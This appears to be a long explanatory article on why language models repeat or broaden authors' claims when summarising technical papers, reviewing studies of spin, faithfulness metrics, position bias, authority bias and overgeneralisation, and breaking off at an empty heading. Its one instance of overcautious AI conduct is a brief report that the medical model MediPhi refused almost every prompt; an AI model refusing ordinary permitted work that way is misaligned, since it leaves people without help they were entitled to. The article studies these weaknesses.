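# Why language models repeat authors' claims when summarising technical papers, and how layered verification tries to prevent it

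## What a summary of a paper can get wrong

Researchers use large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise technical papers. The summaries can present the authors' claims as established findings even where the paper's own results do not support them. To prevent this, developers have built layered pipelines, which replace the single request for a summary with a series of steps. The software lists the paper's claims, checks each against evidence, and only then produces a summary.

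Many researchers now start with AI tools. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in March 2026 and reported the results in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). Nearly half often use AI to gather information and edit text. General-purpose models made up 76% of the tools they mentioned, far ahead of specialised tools for finding literature. Gathering information includes more than summarising papers, so the share who rely on summaries may be smaller.

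### From paper to summary

Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, describes how a PDF reaches the model. Software turns each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and passes both to the model with the user's question. The guide's first sample question is "What are the key findings in this document?" A page of text takes up roughly 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and one request can hold up to 600 pages, so an ordinary paper fits whole, including its tables and appendices.

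That question is an unstructured request. It contains no list of claims the answer must cover, and no separate step checks claims against the tables before the user sees the answer. "Unstructured" refers to the procedure, so a summary with headings and bullet points is still unstructured if it came from one open question. The model has the evidence in its input, but the request does not require it to compare the claims with that evidence.

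The wording of a request can make a large difference. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite paragraphs from computer science papers. When asked only to polish the text, the models softened 3 to 11% of the papers' claims. With most of the prompts that mentioned peer review, they softened 14 to 33%. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra also retracted some claims outright. Two PhD students compared a set of its changes with the full papers and agreed on 18 retractions. Eight retracted claims that both students judged overstated or contradicted, eight retracted the authors' interpretations, and none retracted a claim that both found supported. The models were rewriting rather than summarising, but the results suggest that a recent model can correct an author's overstatement when the request invites it.

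### Three errors, one invented paper

Suppose a team proposes a new way to train image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In the abstract, the team writes "our method is faster". The results table lists training times on ten datasets. The standard method takes 60 minutes on each, while the new method takes 62 minutes on nine of them and 12 minutes on the tenth. The new method's average of 57 minutes supports the claim, but the method is faster on only one of the ten datasets.

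A summary of this paper could go wrong in three ways.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | Compared with the abstract | Compared with the results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical repetition | "The method trains image classifiers faster." | Agrees | Holds on one dataset of ten |
| Overgeneralisation | "The method speeds up machine learning." | Wider than the authors' claim | No data beyond image classifiers |
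| Fabrication | "The method halves memory use." | Absent | Absent |

Uncritical repetition means passing on an author claim, a statement that the authors present as true, without checking it against the evidence. Overgeneralisation widens a finding beyond the scope given in the source, often through a generic, a sentence such as "the treatment is effective" that leaves out for whom and under what conditions. Authors overgeneralise too. Health communication researchers, who explained the problem in Stuff (2025), reviewed over 500 studies from leading medical journals and found that more than half generalised beyond the populations studied. Fabrication, a kind of hallucination, adds content that is not in the source.

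A checker who compares each sentence with the abstract will reject the ones about machine learning and memory, but will accept the one about image classifiers because the abstract contains the same claim.

### Faithful and true

Researchers in automatic summarisation describe this gap using the terms faithfulness and factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source and factuality as agreement with the world. The survey takes the distinction from Maynez and colleagues, whose *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) contrasts summaries, which have to keep to their source, with open-ended writing such as stories, which calls for invention.

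A sentence in a summary can be true or faithful to its source without being both. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. The invented paper produces the reverse, a summary faithful to a misleading sentence. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), a paper on hospital discharge notes, describes sentences taken straight from the source as "always faithful by definition". A program that only copied the boldest claim from every abstract would get a perfect score for faithfulness, so a low hallucination rate is no evidence that a model avoids uncritical repetition.

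When the source is a whole paper, a summary can agree with one passage and conflict with another. In the invented paper, the abstract and the table are inconsistent, so whether a summary counts as faithful depends on which of them the checker looks at.

### How often authors overstate

Repeating an abstract's claims can do harm because abstracts sometimes overclaim, meaning that they go further than the paper's own evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores claims from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), and notes that overstated claims are "rarely outright false". Its worked example rewords one claim from a paper on embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences) several times, leaving the evidence unchanged. A cautious version, saying that observations "suggest" that a drift of the embeddings is one of several dynamics,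 scored 0.1. A version claiming to "formally prove" where the embeddings converge scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof.

Medical researchers use the broader term spin for reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data warrant. The idea reached scientific writing in a 1995 article by Horton on authors' rhetoric, according to van Hoesel's *A Brief Overview of Spin*, and the most cited investigation is by Boutron and colleagues (2010). Typical practices include stressing a favourable subgroup, claiming that two treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference, and using hype words such as "crucial". The definition in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) includes unintentional strategies. Spin can also occur without an overclaim, as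 when every sentence in an abstract is accurate but the abstract lists one significant outcome and omits five null ones.

*Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, a survey by Yuan and Tan for the Peer Review Congress, directly counted spin in 423 medical AI studies. The studies came from a search of three medical databases, were published in 2023, and all concerned computer models for tasks such as diagnosis or prognosis. One reviewer read the results and discussion, in both the abstract and the body, and recorded signs of spin on a form adapted from an existing checklist. A second reviewer repeated the work only where there was uncertainty.

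| Practice | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong statements in the body, such as "clearly shows" | 300 | 71% |
| Abstract conclusions that focus selectively on significant results | 236 | 56% |
| Qualifiers in the abstract that hint at stronger findings than likely warranted | 203 | 48% |
| Recommendations for clinical practice without external validation in the same study | 101 | 24% |
| Leading words in the title | 38 | 9% |

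Some rows are more reliable than others. "Clearly shows" may fairly describe a clear result, so the 71% is not a rate of overclaiming. The 24% is more reliable because a reader can check whether a study includes external validation, a test of the model on data from outside the set its developers used. Most of the other judgements depend on one person's reading.

Rates of spin in other fields vary widely with the definition. A 2017 review of 31 studies, which van Hoesel cites, reported shares of abstracts with spin ranging from 9.6% to 83.6%. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* identifies spin in 25 of 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer. In 20 of the trials, the authors described unfavourable results optimistically, for instance by calling a nonsignificant difference "encouraging". *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature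 Using Large Language Models* reports spin in 296 of 663 psychiatry abstracts, or 45%. A language model rated those abstracts after matching the reference labels in 96% of test runs.

Speed claims like the one in the invented paper have been checked in computational physics. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. Of those 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. This meant that the standard method was either less efficient than the best available or slowed by being set to a higher accuracy than the new method achieved. When McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to reproduce results from ten articles, the standard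 method did better in seven cases.

Averages over many datasets can create a similar problem. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers claim "state-of-the-art" performance in their abstracts, writes Oh (2026) in *Position*, and such claims commonly rest on a mean score. Oh compared the top models on ten public leaderboards in pairs and applied three tests to the leader of each pair: whether it won on more than 60% of the datasets, whether its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences between datasets, and whether more than a fifth of the datasets would have to be removed to reverse the order. The leader failed at least one test in over half of the comparisons, with failure rates from 39% to 75% depending on the leaderboard.

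The invented method fails all three. It wins on 10% of the datasets, its lead of 3 minutes is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 16 minutes, and dropping a single dataset reverses the order. Oh studied leaderboards rather than the text of papers, so the rates measure how fragile the evidence for such claims can be, not how many authors overclaim.

The strength of a claim also changes within a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how firmly the main result is stated in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of about 14,000 articles. The discussion was the most cautious in six of the eight journals. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, all three parts were similar. All the journals belong to one publisher, and the ratings come from one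 model without a human check, which Thelwall defends because the study is about how a model interprets the wording. In the fields of the six journals, a model that can read only the abstract, perhaps because the article is behind a paywall, is working from a more confident statement of the result than the one in the discussion.

Whether spin changes readers' beliefs is less settled. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which clinical cancer researchers judged a treatment more beneficial when the abstract contained spin. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* found that spin in news stories also raised estimates of a treatment's benefit among 900 patients and carers. But van Hoesel also cites two trials, one of them van Hoesel's own, that found spin had no effect on how readers perceived a treatment.

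### The vocabulary of checking

Claim extraction means listing a paper's claims as separate, checkable statements with their locations. It needs a rule for what counts as a claim. James and colleagues accept a sentence if it presents an original claim, finding or result central to the paper's contributions, and they exclude background and descriptions of earlier work. Under this rule, the abstracts and introductions alone of 872 machine learning papers yielded 10,641 claims, about twelve per paper.

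An entailment judgement is a decision about whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, the row in the invented table with 12 minutes against 60 supports "faster on the tenth dataset", contradicts "slower on every dataset" and is neutral on memory use. Some checkers use fewer categories. FactCC, which *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) discusses, sorts summary sentences into entailed and not entailed, so it cannot distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete invention.

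The value of a judgement about a claim depends on the passage used to check it. An intra-document check tests a claim against the methods, results, tables and figures of the same paper. It would catch "our method is faster" if a person or program compared the claim with all ten rows of the table. It would also catch the discrepancy in three articles from McGreivy and Hakim's review, where the abstract reported a weaker baseline than the one in the results or appendix.

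A cross-source check tests a claim against other papers, data or code. It is needed when a paper is internally consistent but still misleading. If a physics article omits the existence of a much faster standard solver, rereading the article won't reveal the omission.

### Human readers

The alternative to a model's summary is usually a press release, a news story or a colleague's account, and people repeat and inflate authors' claims too. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them. In 40% of the releases, the advice to readers was more direct than in the paper. Of the releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger main claim about cause and effect than the paper did. Of those about research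 on animals, cells or simulations, 36% drew stronger conclusions about humans.

When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration relative to each paper. They noted that many papers already contain exaggeration, so they expected their rates to be underestimates. They cite an earlier study in which only four of 41 news stories about randomised trials contained spin that was absent from the journal abstract.

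Scholars make related mistakes when writing for other scholars. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) found 46 earlier studies of quotation errors in medicine, covering 32,000 quotations and references. A quotation error occurs when a reference does not support the statement that cites it.

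## Explanations for why models repeat what authors say

The evidence fits several explanations for why models repeat claims uncritically. A model may have learned from summaries that authors wrote of their own papers. It may rely on the wording and position of the abstract, or accept text because it sounds expert. Or it may repeat claims because it was told to summarise the paper, not evaluate it. Most of the experiments concern related tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or spotting false medical advice. They show that these mechanisms exist, but provide less evidence of how much each contributes to summaries of papers.

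### Training and scoring

Developers need examples of good summaries to train or test a summariser, and for scientific papers the easiest ones to find are in the papers themselves. The arXiv and PubMed collections that Cohan and colleagues released in 2018 pair the body of each article with its abstract, which serves as the correct answer. SciTLDR, a collection of about 5,400 very short summaries, combines some written by the papers' authors with others written by graduate students, as Lyu and Ke explain in *Not too long do read* (2025). A model that learns from such pairs learns to write what the authors would have written. When an abstract overclaims, the model is trained to reproduce the overclaim, or is tested against a summary that contains it.

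Some collections avoid this. CiteSum, which Lyu and Ke also describe, takes its summaries from sentences in later papers that cite the work. These sentences come from outsiders, but they often cover only the aspect the citing paper needed.

Scores based on shared words can penalise a summary for correcting a claim. ROUGE-1, a common one, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference summary and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary. Suppose the reference for the invented paper on image classifiers is "our method is faster". The summary "the method is faster" shares three of its four words with the reference, so P, R and the score are all 0.75. The accurate summary, "the method is faster on one dataset of ten", shares the same three words but has nine in total, which lowers P to 0.33 and the score to 0.46.

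Faithfulness scores compare the summary with the source document instead. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes two of them. SummaC checks whether the source entails the summary, and BLANC measures how much the summary helps a language model fill in words that have been hidden in the source. Neither uses evidence from outside the document.

Even within a document, the usual way of combining scores can hide a contradiction. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, recommend checking each summary sentence against every section separately and keeping the highest score. Of the three ways they tried to combine section scores, this one agreed best with human judgements on average. It suits ordinary sentences, which only one section may discuss, but it also counts a sentence as faithful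 if any section supports it. If the introduction of the invented paper repeats "our method is faster", a summary that makes the same claim gets the highest score even if the table contradicts it.

Some researchers go further and train models to follow a text even when it is false, so that models don't override a user's documents with facts memorised in training. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, include false passages among their training examples. They take a fact from the database Wikidata, replace the correct answer with a similar wrong one, and have GPT-4o write a passage around it. They then reward the model for giving the wrong answer. An earlier paper, *Context-DPO* (2024), labels a response "faithful" if it follows such a passage and "stubborn" if it does not.

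This kind of training made a model more likely to follow false passages in tests by Si and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the false passage's answer to a question 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a version with ordinary fine-tuning and 73% for one trained with Context-DPO. Larger models without this extra training ranged from 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for DeepSeek R1, so size alone doesn't determine how closely a model follows a false text.

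The tests used short questions with one-phrase answers, and they don't show whether the companies behind the main chat assistants train on similar data. Training can make a model more likely to repeat false claims from a text, but how much it contributes to such repetition in those assistants' summaries is unknown.

Not every test of faithfulness rewards repetition. FaithEval is a set of 4,992 questions with passages, some of which contradict common knowledge. For those, a model should answer consistently with the passage even if the answer is factually wrong, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Other questions come with documents that disagree with each other, and the correct response is to report the conflict, according to *aiXamine* (2025). A model that did the same with a single paper would point out that the invented paper's abstract and table don't match.

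### Copying and position

Models also stay closer to an abstract's wording than researchers do. Lyu and Ke built BiomedTLDR, a collection of 35,626 pairs of abstracts and researchers' summaries, mostly from biology and medicine. The summaries are short notes that researchers had attached to items in the reference lists of their review articles. Lyu and Ke then had five open models summarise the same abstracts, after showing them five examples and the length of the researcher's summary.

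| Writer | Average length in words | Words not in the abstract | Overlap with the abstract (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 35% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 33% | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 39% | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 40% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 38% | 0.25 |
| Researchers | 25 | 46% | 0.14 |

Part of the difference comes from the length of the summaries and the material each group had read. Most of the models wrote far more than the researchers, and a longer summary has more room to overlap with the abstract. The researchers had probably read some of the papers in full, while the models saw only abstracts. Length explains less of the difference for Gemma 3, whose summaries were almost as short as the researchers' but still used fewer new words. Lyu and Ke switched off the reasoning modes of the three models that had them, so the results may not hold for models that reason before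 they answer.

A model can also state a paper's claim as fact without copying its wording. "The technique cuts training time" makes the same claim as "our method is faster" but shares almost no words with it. The researchers' notes weren't always detached either. One begins "This paper shows how", and verbs such as "shows" and "demonstrates" were common among the new words that both people and models added. BiomedTLDR is good evidence that models borrow more wording than people do, but it doesn't measure whether they state more overclaims as fact.

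A claim's position in a paper could matter because models have tended to use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle. The abstract comes first and the conclusions last, with the tables that might contradict them in between. The abstract and conclusions also tend to be the most confident parts. In the six journals where the discussion was the most cautious part, Thelwall found that the main result was sometimes stated most strongly in the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and sometimes in the conclusions.

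Wan and colleagues looked for this pattern in summaries of 100 arXiv and 100 PubMed papers, written by six models from 2024 or earlier. They divided each paper into five sections. For most models, summary sentences about the middle sections were less faithful than those about the first and last. They measured faithfulness with an automatic checker, MiniCheck, which was less reliable on the arXiv summaries. In an earlier test against human labels, its balanced accuracy was 85% for PubMed summaries and 62% for arXiv summaries, compared with 50% for guessing.

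They also moved the most important sections to the beginning, middle or end of the input. This changed GPT-4o's overall faithfulness by at most 0.9 points on the arXiv papers and 2.1 points on the PubMed papers. Such small changes suggest that the middle sections may be harder to summarise for reasons other than their position, perhaps because they contain dense methods and mathematics.

Whether a model uses the middle of a paper at all is more relevant to uncritical repetition. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to extract passages as evidence for their summaries. All the base models neglected the middle of the documents, although the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one dataset. Training on documents with their parts shuffled could reduce the bias but made the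 evidence and citations worse.

Newer models do much better at finding information in the middle of their input. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The DeepSeek models' accuracy varied less across positions when they reasoned before answering.

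Li and colleagues then examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. Reasoning may help in the same way when an abstract conflicts with a table. But the questions in this test specified what to look for, whereas a request for a summary doesn't direct the model to a particular row of a table.

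Position bias is well established in older and smaller models, but it looks like a weak explanation for why the strongest current models repeat a paper's claims when summarising that paper alone.

### Text that sounds expert

Models may treat a paper's authoritative tone as a sign that its claims are true. The largest test of this idea is a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts that contained false medical information, according to a *Lancet* comment reposted as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

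*Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the authors' institution, Mount Sinai, describes three sources of the false claims. The team added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, collected health myths from Reddit, and used 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

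HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that, with neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 prompts (31.7%). The rate was 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, concluded that the way a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct.

The gap between notes and posts can't establish that on its own, because the two sets contained different claims. Myths that circulate on Reddit have often attracted rebuttals, which a model may have seen in training, but there are no rebuttals of a recommendation that a researcher invented last year.

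A second part of the study gives clearer evidence because it kept the claims the same. The team ran each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a different logical fallacy each time, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that two of the ten fallacies made models more likely to accept the claim. One attributed it to a senior clinician with long experience, and the other warned of serious consequences for anyone who ignored it. Most of the rest lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Saying that many people supported the claim cut the acceptance rate to 11.9%. Expert endorsement therefore makes models more likely to accept a claim, and journal articles contain plenty of it but few appeals to popularity.

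GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, and Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

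People also tend to believe what they read. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites Markowitz and Hancock's finding that language models have a stronger truth bias than humans, meaning they are more likely to judge statements true.

The medical results make it likely that authority plays some part in how models treat papers, but the tasks differ. A model can use general medical knowledge to reject the cold milk claim, but it can only check "our method is faster" against the paper's table.

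### What "summarise" asks for

A summary normally describes what a document contains. By that definition, a model that repeats an author's claim has done its job, and one that adds objections has done something the user didn't request. Many users want the authors' position. A summary can give it without endorsing it, with a phrase such as "the authors report that their method is faster", which is true even if the method is slower. But readers still don't know whether the paper's results table supports the claim.

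People often word their requests as if the paper's claims were sound. The sample question in Anthropic's guide asks about a document's "key findings", which implies that whatever the paper reports was actually found. For BiomedTLDR, Lyu and Ke instructed the models to focus on "novel approaches, significant results, and broader implications", which are roughly the things authors exaggerate. They also asked the models to be precise, but not to check the claims.

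Some developers deliberately keep models from judging the papers they summarise. *TreeReader* (2025) describes a reading tool that shows a paper as a tree of section summaries with links to the source text. Its developers restricted the model to summarising because the model's own knowledge of the field might be outdated or wrong. This protects readers from mistaken corrections, but it also stops the model from using the knowledge it would need to recognise a weak baseline.

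Users can instead ask the model for judgement. The prompt in *AI-Facilitated Analysis of Abstracts and Conclusions* (2025) divides an abstract into small units of information and specifies where the paper should support each one. The model must check that a stated main result accurately reflects data, figures, tables or factual statements in the results section. For a highlighted method, it looks for a full description in the methods section and, if the abstract calls the method effective or new, for supporting data in the results.

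There is direct evidence that such wording matters, though again it comes from neighbouring tasks. Mentioning peer review had an effect in the rewriting experiments by Liao and colleagues. *When helpfulness backfires* describes a test of five leading models on medical requests that rested on a false premise about equivalent drugs. The models complied in up to 100% of cases, although they had the knowledge to recognise the error. They rejected a larger share of the requests when the prompt said that they could refuse and stressed recalling the relevant facts.

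Of the four explanations, this one has the best experimental support, because when researchers changed the request, the models' behaviour changed too. It is also the easiest to act on. However, a model asked for criticism may report faults that aren't there.

### Why confidence gives no warning

Software could flag wrongly repeated claims if the model were less certain of them. One way to measure certainty is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

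Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The software samples several answers, ten in the main experiments, and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in a group, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times whether the method in the invented paper is faster. If all ten answers repeat the abstract, there is one group with p = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, H = 0, the lowest possible value. If five answers say that the method is faster and five say that it is faster on only one dataset, there are two groups with p = 0.5, and H = −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.69. With a split of nine to one, H is 0.33. A lower H counts as a better score, so a model that is wrong every time scores better than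 one that is right half the time.

Farquhar and colleagues wrote that semantic entropy does not help when a model's outputs are "systematically bad", for example because it learned a common misconception in training. It works well for errors that vary. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

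Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detection methods catch errors that a model repeats. They asked models trivia and science questions, sampled 15 more answers to each, and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Asking the model to judge its own answer also worked less well on repeated errors (0.53 to 0.75) than on varying ones (0.67 to 0.85), but the gap was smaller. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

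Neither team tested errors that came from a document. But an overclaim in an abstract is likely to produce repeated errors, because every sample starts from the same abstract. This makes it risky to treat agreement between samples as a sign of truth. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* does this when it describes low-entropy answers as "more trustworthy".

A second model can help catch errors that come from the first model's memory. When Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector, which combines signals from inside both models. The advantage may be smaller for summaries of papers, because two models with different memories still read the same abstract and may both repeat its claims.

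### How to tell the causes apart

A model could repeat a paper's abstract because it comes first, is written with authority, resembles the summaries in training data, or contains what a user asking for key findings seems to want. These features occur together in an ordinary paper, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers would need to use papers with known overclaims and change one feature at a time.

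| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train one copy of a model on authors' abstracts and another on summaries by outside researchers | The first copy repeats more overclaims |
| Position | Move the contradicting table to the front and the abstract to the middle | The model repeats fewer overclaims |
| Expert-sounding text | Present the same claims and data as a journal article and as an anonymous blog post | The model challenges the blog post more often |
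| The request | Ask for a plain summary, then for a summary that marks unsupported claims | The second request yields fewer unmarked overclaims |

Each test also needs to check that the model can detect the overclaim. For the invented paper, the tester could ask the model on how many of the ten datasets the new method is faster. If the model answers "one" but still writes "the method is faster" in its summary, it can read the table, so the error comes from how it uses the information. If it answers "ten", it has misread the evidence, and asking for a more critical summary may not help.

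Running the same model with and without reasoning would be another way to test whether position causes models to repeat overclaims. Li and colleagues found that reasoning removed most of the effect of position on question answering. If a model repeats overclaims at the same rate with and without reasoning, position is unlikely to be the main cause.

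## Experiments that compare summaries with their sources

Several teams have compared models' summaries with the original papers, but they looked for different errors. The largest study counted claims that were broader in the summary than in the paper. Another used medical abstracts with and without spin, and comes closest to directly testing whether models repeat claims uncritically. In smaller studies, people looked for fabrication or judged whether a summary was good enough to publish. Almost all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

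### Claims that become broader

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from eight leading journals, four medical (such as *The Lancet*) and four multidisciplinary (such as *Nature*). The 100 full articles reported clinical studies and came from the same medical journals.

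Two coders read the results in every abstract, article and summary. They classed a text's conclusions as generalised if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, such as "the treatment is effective" where the authors wrote "was effective"
- a recommendation, such as advice to offer a therapy where the authors only reported that patients benefited from it.

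All other texts had restricted conclusions. A third researcher independently coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

In one abstract about women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional risk factor kept at a healthy level "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes". The model changed the past tense to the present and turned an association into a cause.

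Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of each model's summaries had them when the request was simply to summarise the abstract.

| Model | Group | Summaries with generalised conclusions | Change from the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34 | +14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50 | +30 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | 51 | +31 |
| Claude 2 | Older | 19 | −1 |
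| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65 | +45 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41 | +21 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | 89 | +69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31 | +11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40 | +20 |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46 | +26 |

The last column shows the number of abstracts whose conclusions a model broadened minus the number whose conclusions it narrowed. For ChatGPT-4o, this is 48 minus 3, or 45. The paper's best-known result is that the worst three models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. That range covers three different prompts. DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% of cases when given the plain request, and LLaMA 3.3 did so in 73% when asked to avoid inaccuracies.

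Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. The exceptions were the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But ChatGPT-4.5, which is among the six, differed little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not. Their net increases were 21 and 20, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.064. In the preprint, Peters and Chin-Yee set the threshold for this analysis at 0.025, which ChatGPT-4.5 does not meet either. Differences between models at the extremes are much clearer, such as the gap between LLaMA 3.3 and any Claude model.

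### Whether broader means wrong

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that this coding detects changes in wording, not exaggeration. Grawitch argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually cautious, so almost any rewording will look broader. Grawitch also argues that readers expect a summary to explain what a study means, and that authors generalise freely in their discussion sections. On this view, the models wrote ordinary summaries, and the coders penalised them for being less cautious than abstracts.

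The paper's figures support part of this objection. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the four older models' overgeneralisations by type, and for every model and prompt, the total equals the number of summaries that changed from the past tense to the present. The definitions probably explain this, because a generic is always in the present tense and a recommendation usually is. In practice, the total counts summaries that introduced a present-tense result.

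Some of those changes are harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. GPT-3.5's summary said the results suggest that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. That summary counts as an overgeneralisation, just like the one about diabetes.

Other parts of the objection are weaker. Besides using abstracts as a baseline, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 600 summaries with the full articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles. (The odds are the share of texts with such a conclusion divided by the share without one.) In Thelwall's ratings, discussion sections were not always bolder than abstracts, although those ratings measured confidence rather than scope.

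Wording can also change what readers believe. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople judged the generics more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. Peters and colleagues also cite earlier work in which undergraduates rated generics as more generalisable than the same claims in the past tense. A scientist might therefore read "the treatment is effective" as shorthand for one trial's result, while a patient might take it as a general truth.

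The rates measure how often the wording became broader, which only sometimes misleads, so Grawitch is right that they do not measure how often summaries mislead. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, blurs this difference when it states that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether any conclusion was accurate.

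For the same reason, their study cannot detect uncritical repetition. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained generalised conclusions. Some of those conclusions may have gone beyond the evidence, but a summary that repeated them still counted as faithful.

### The same trial with and without spin

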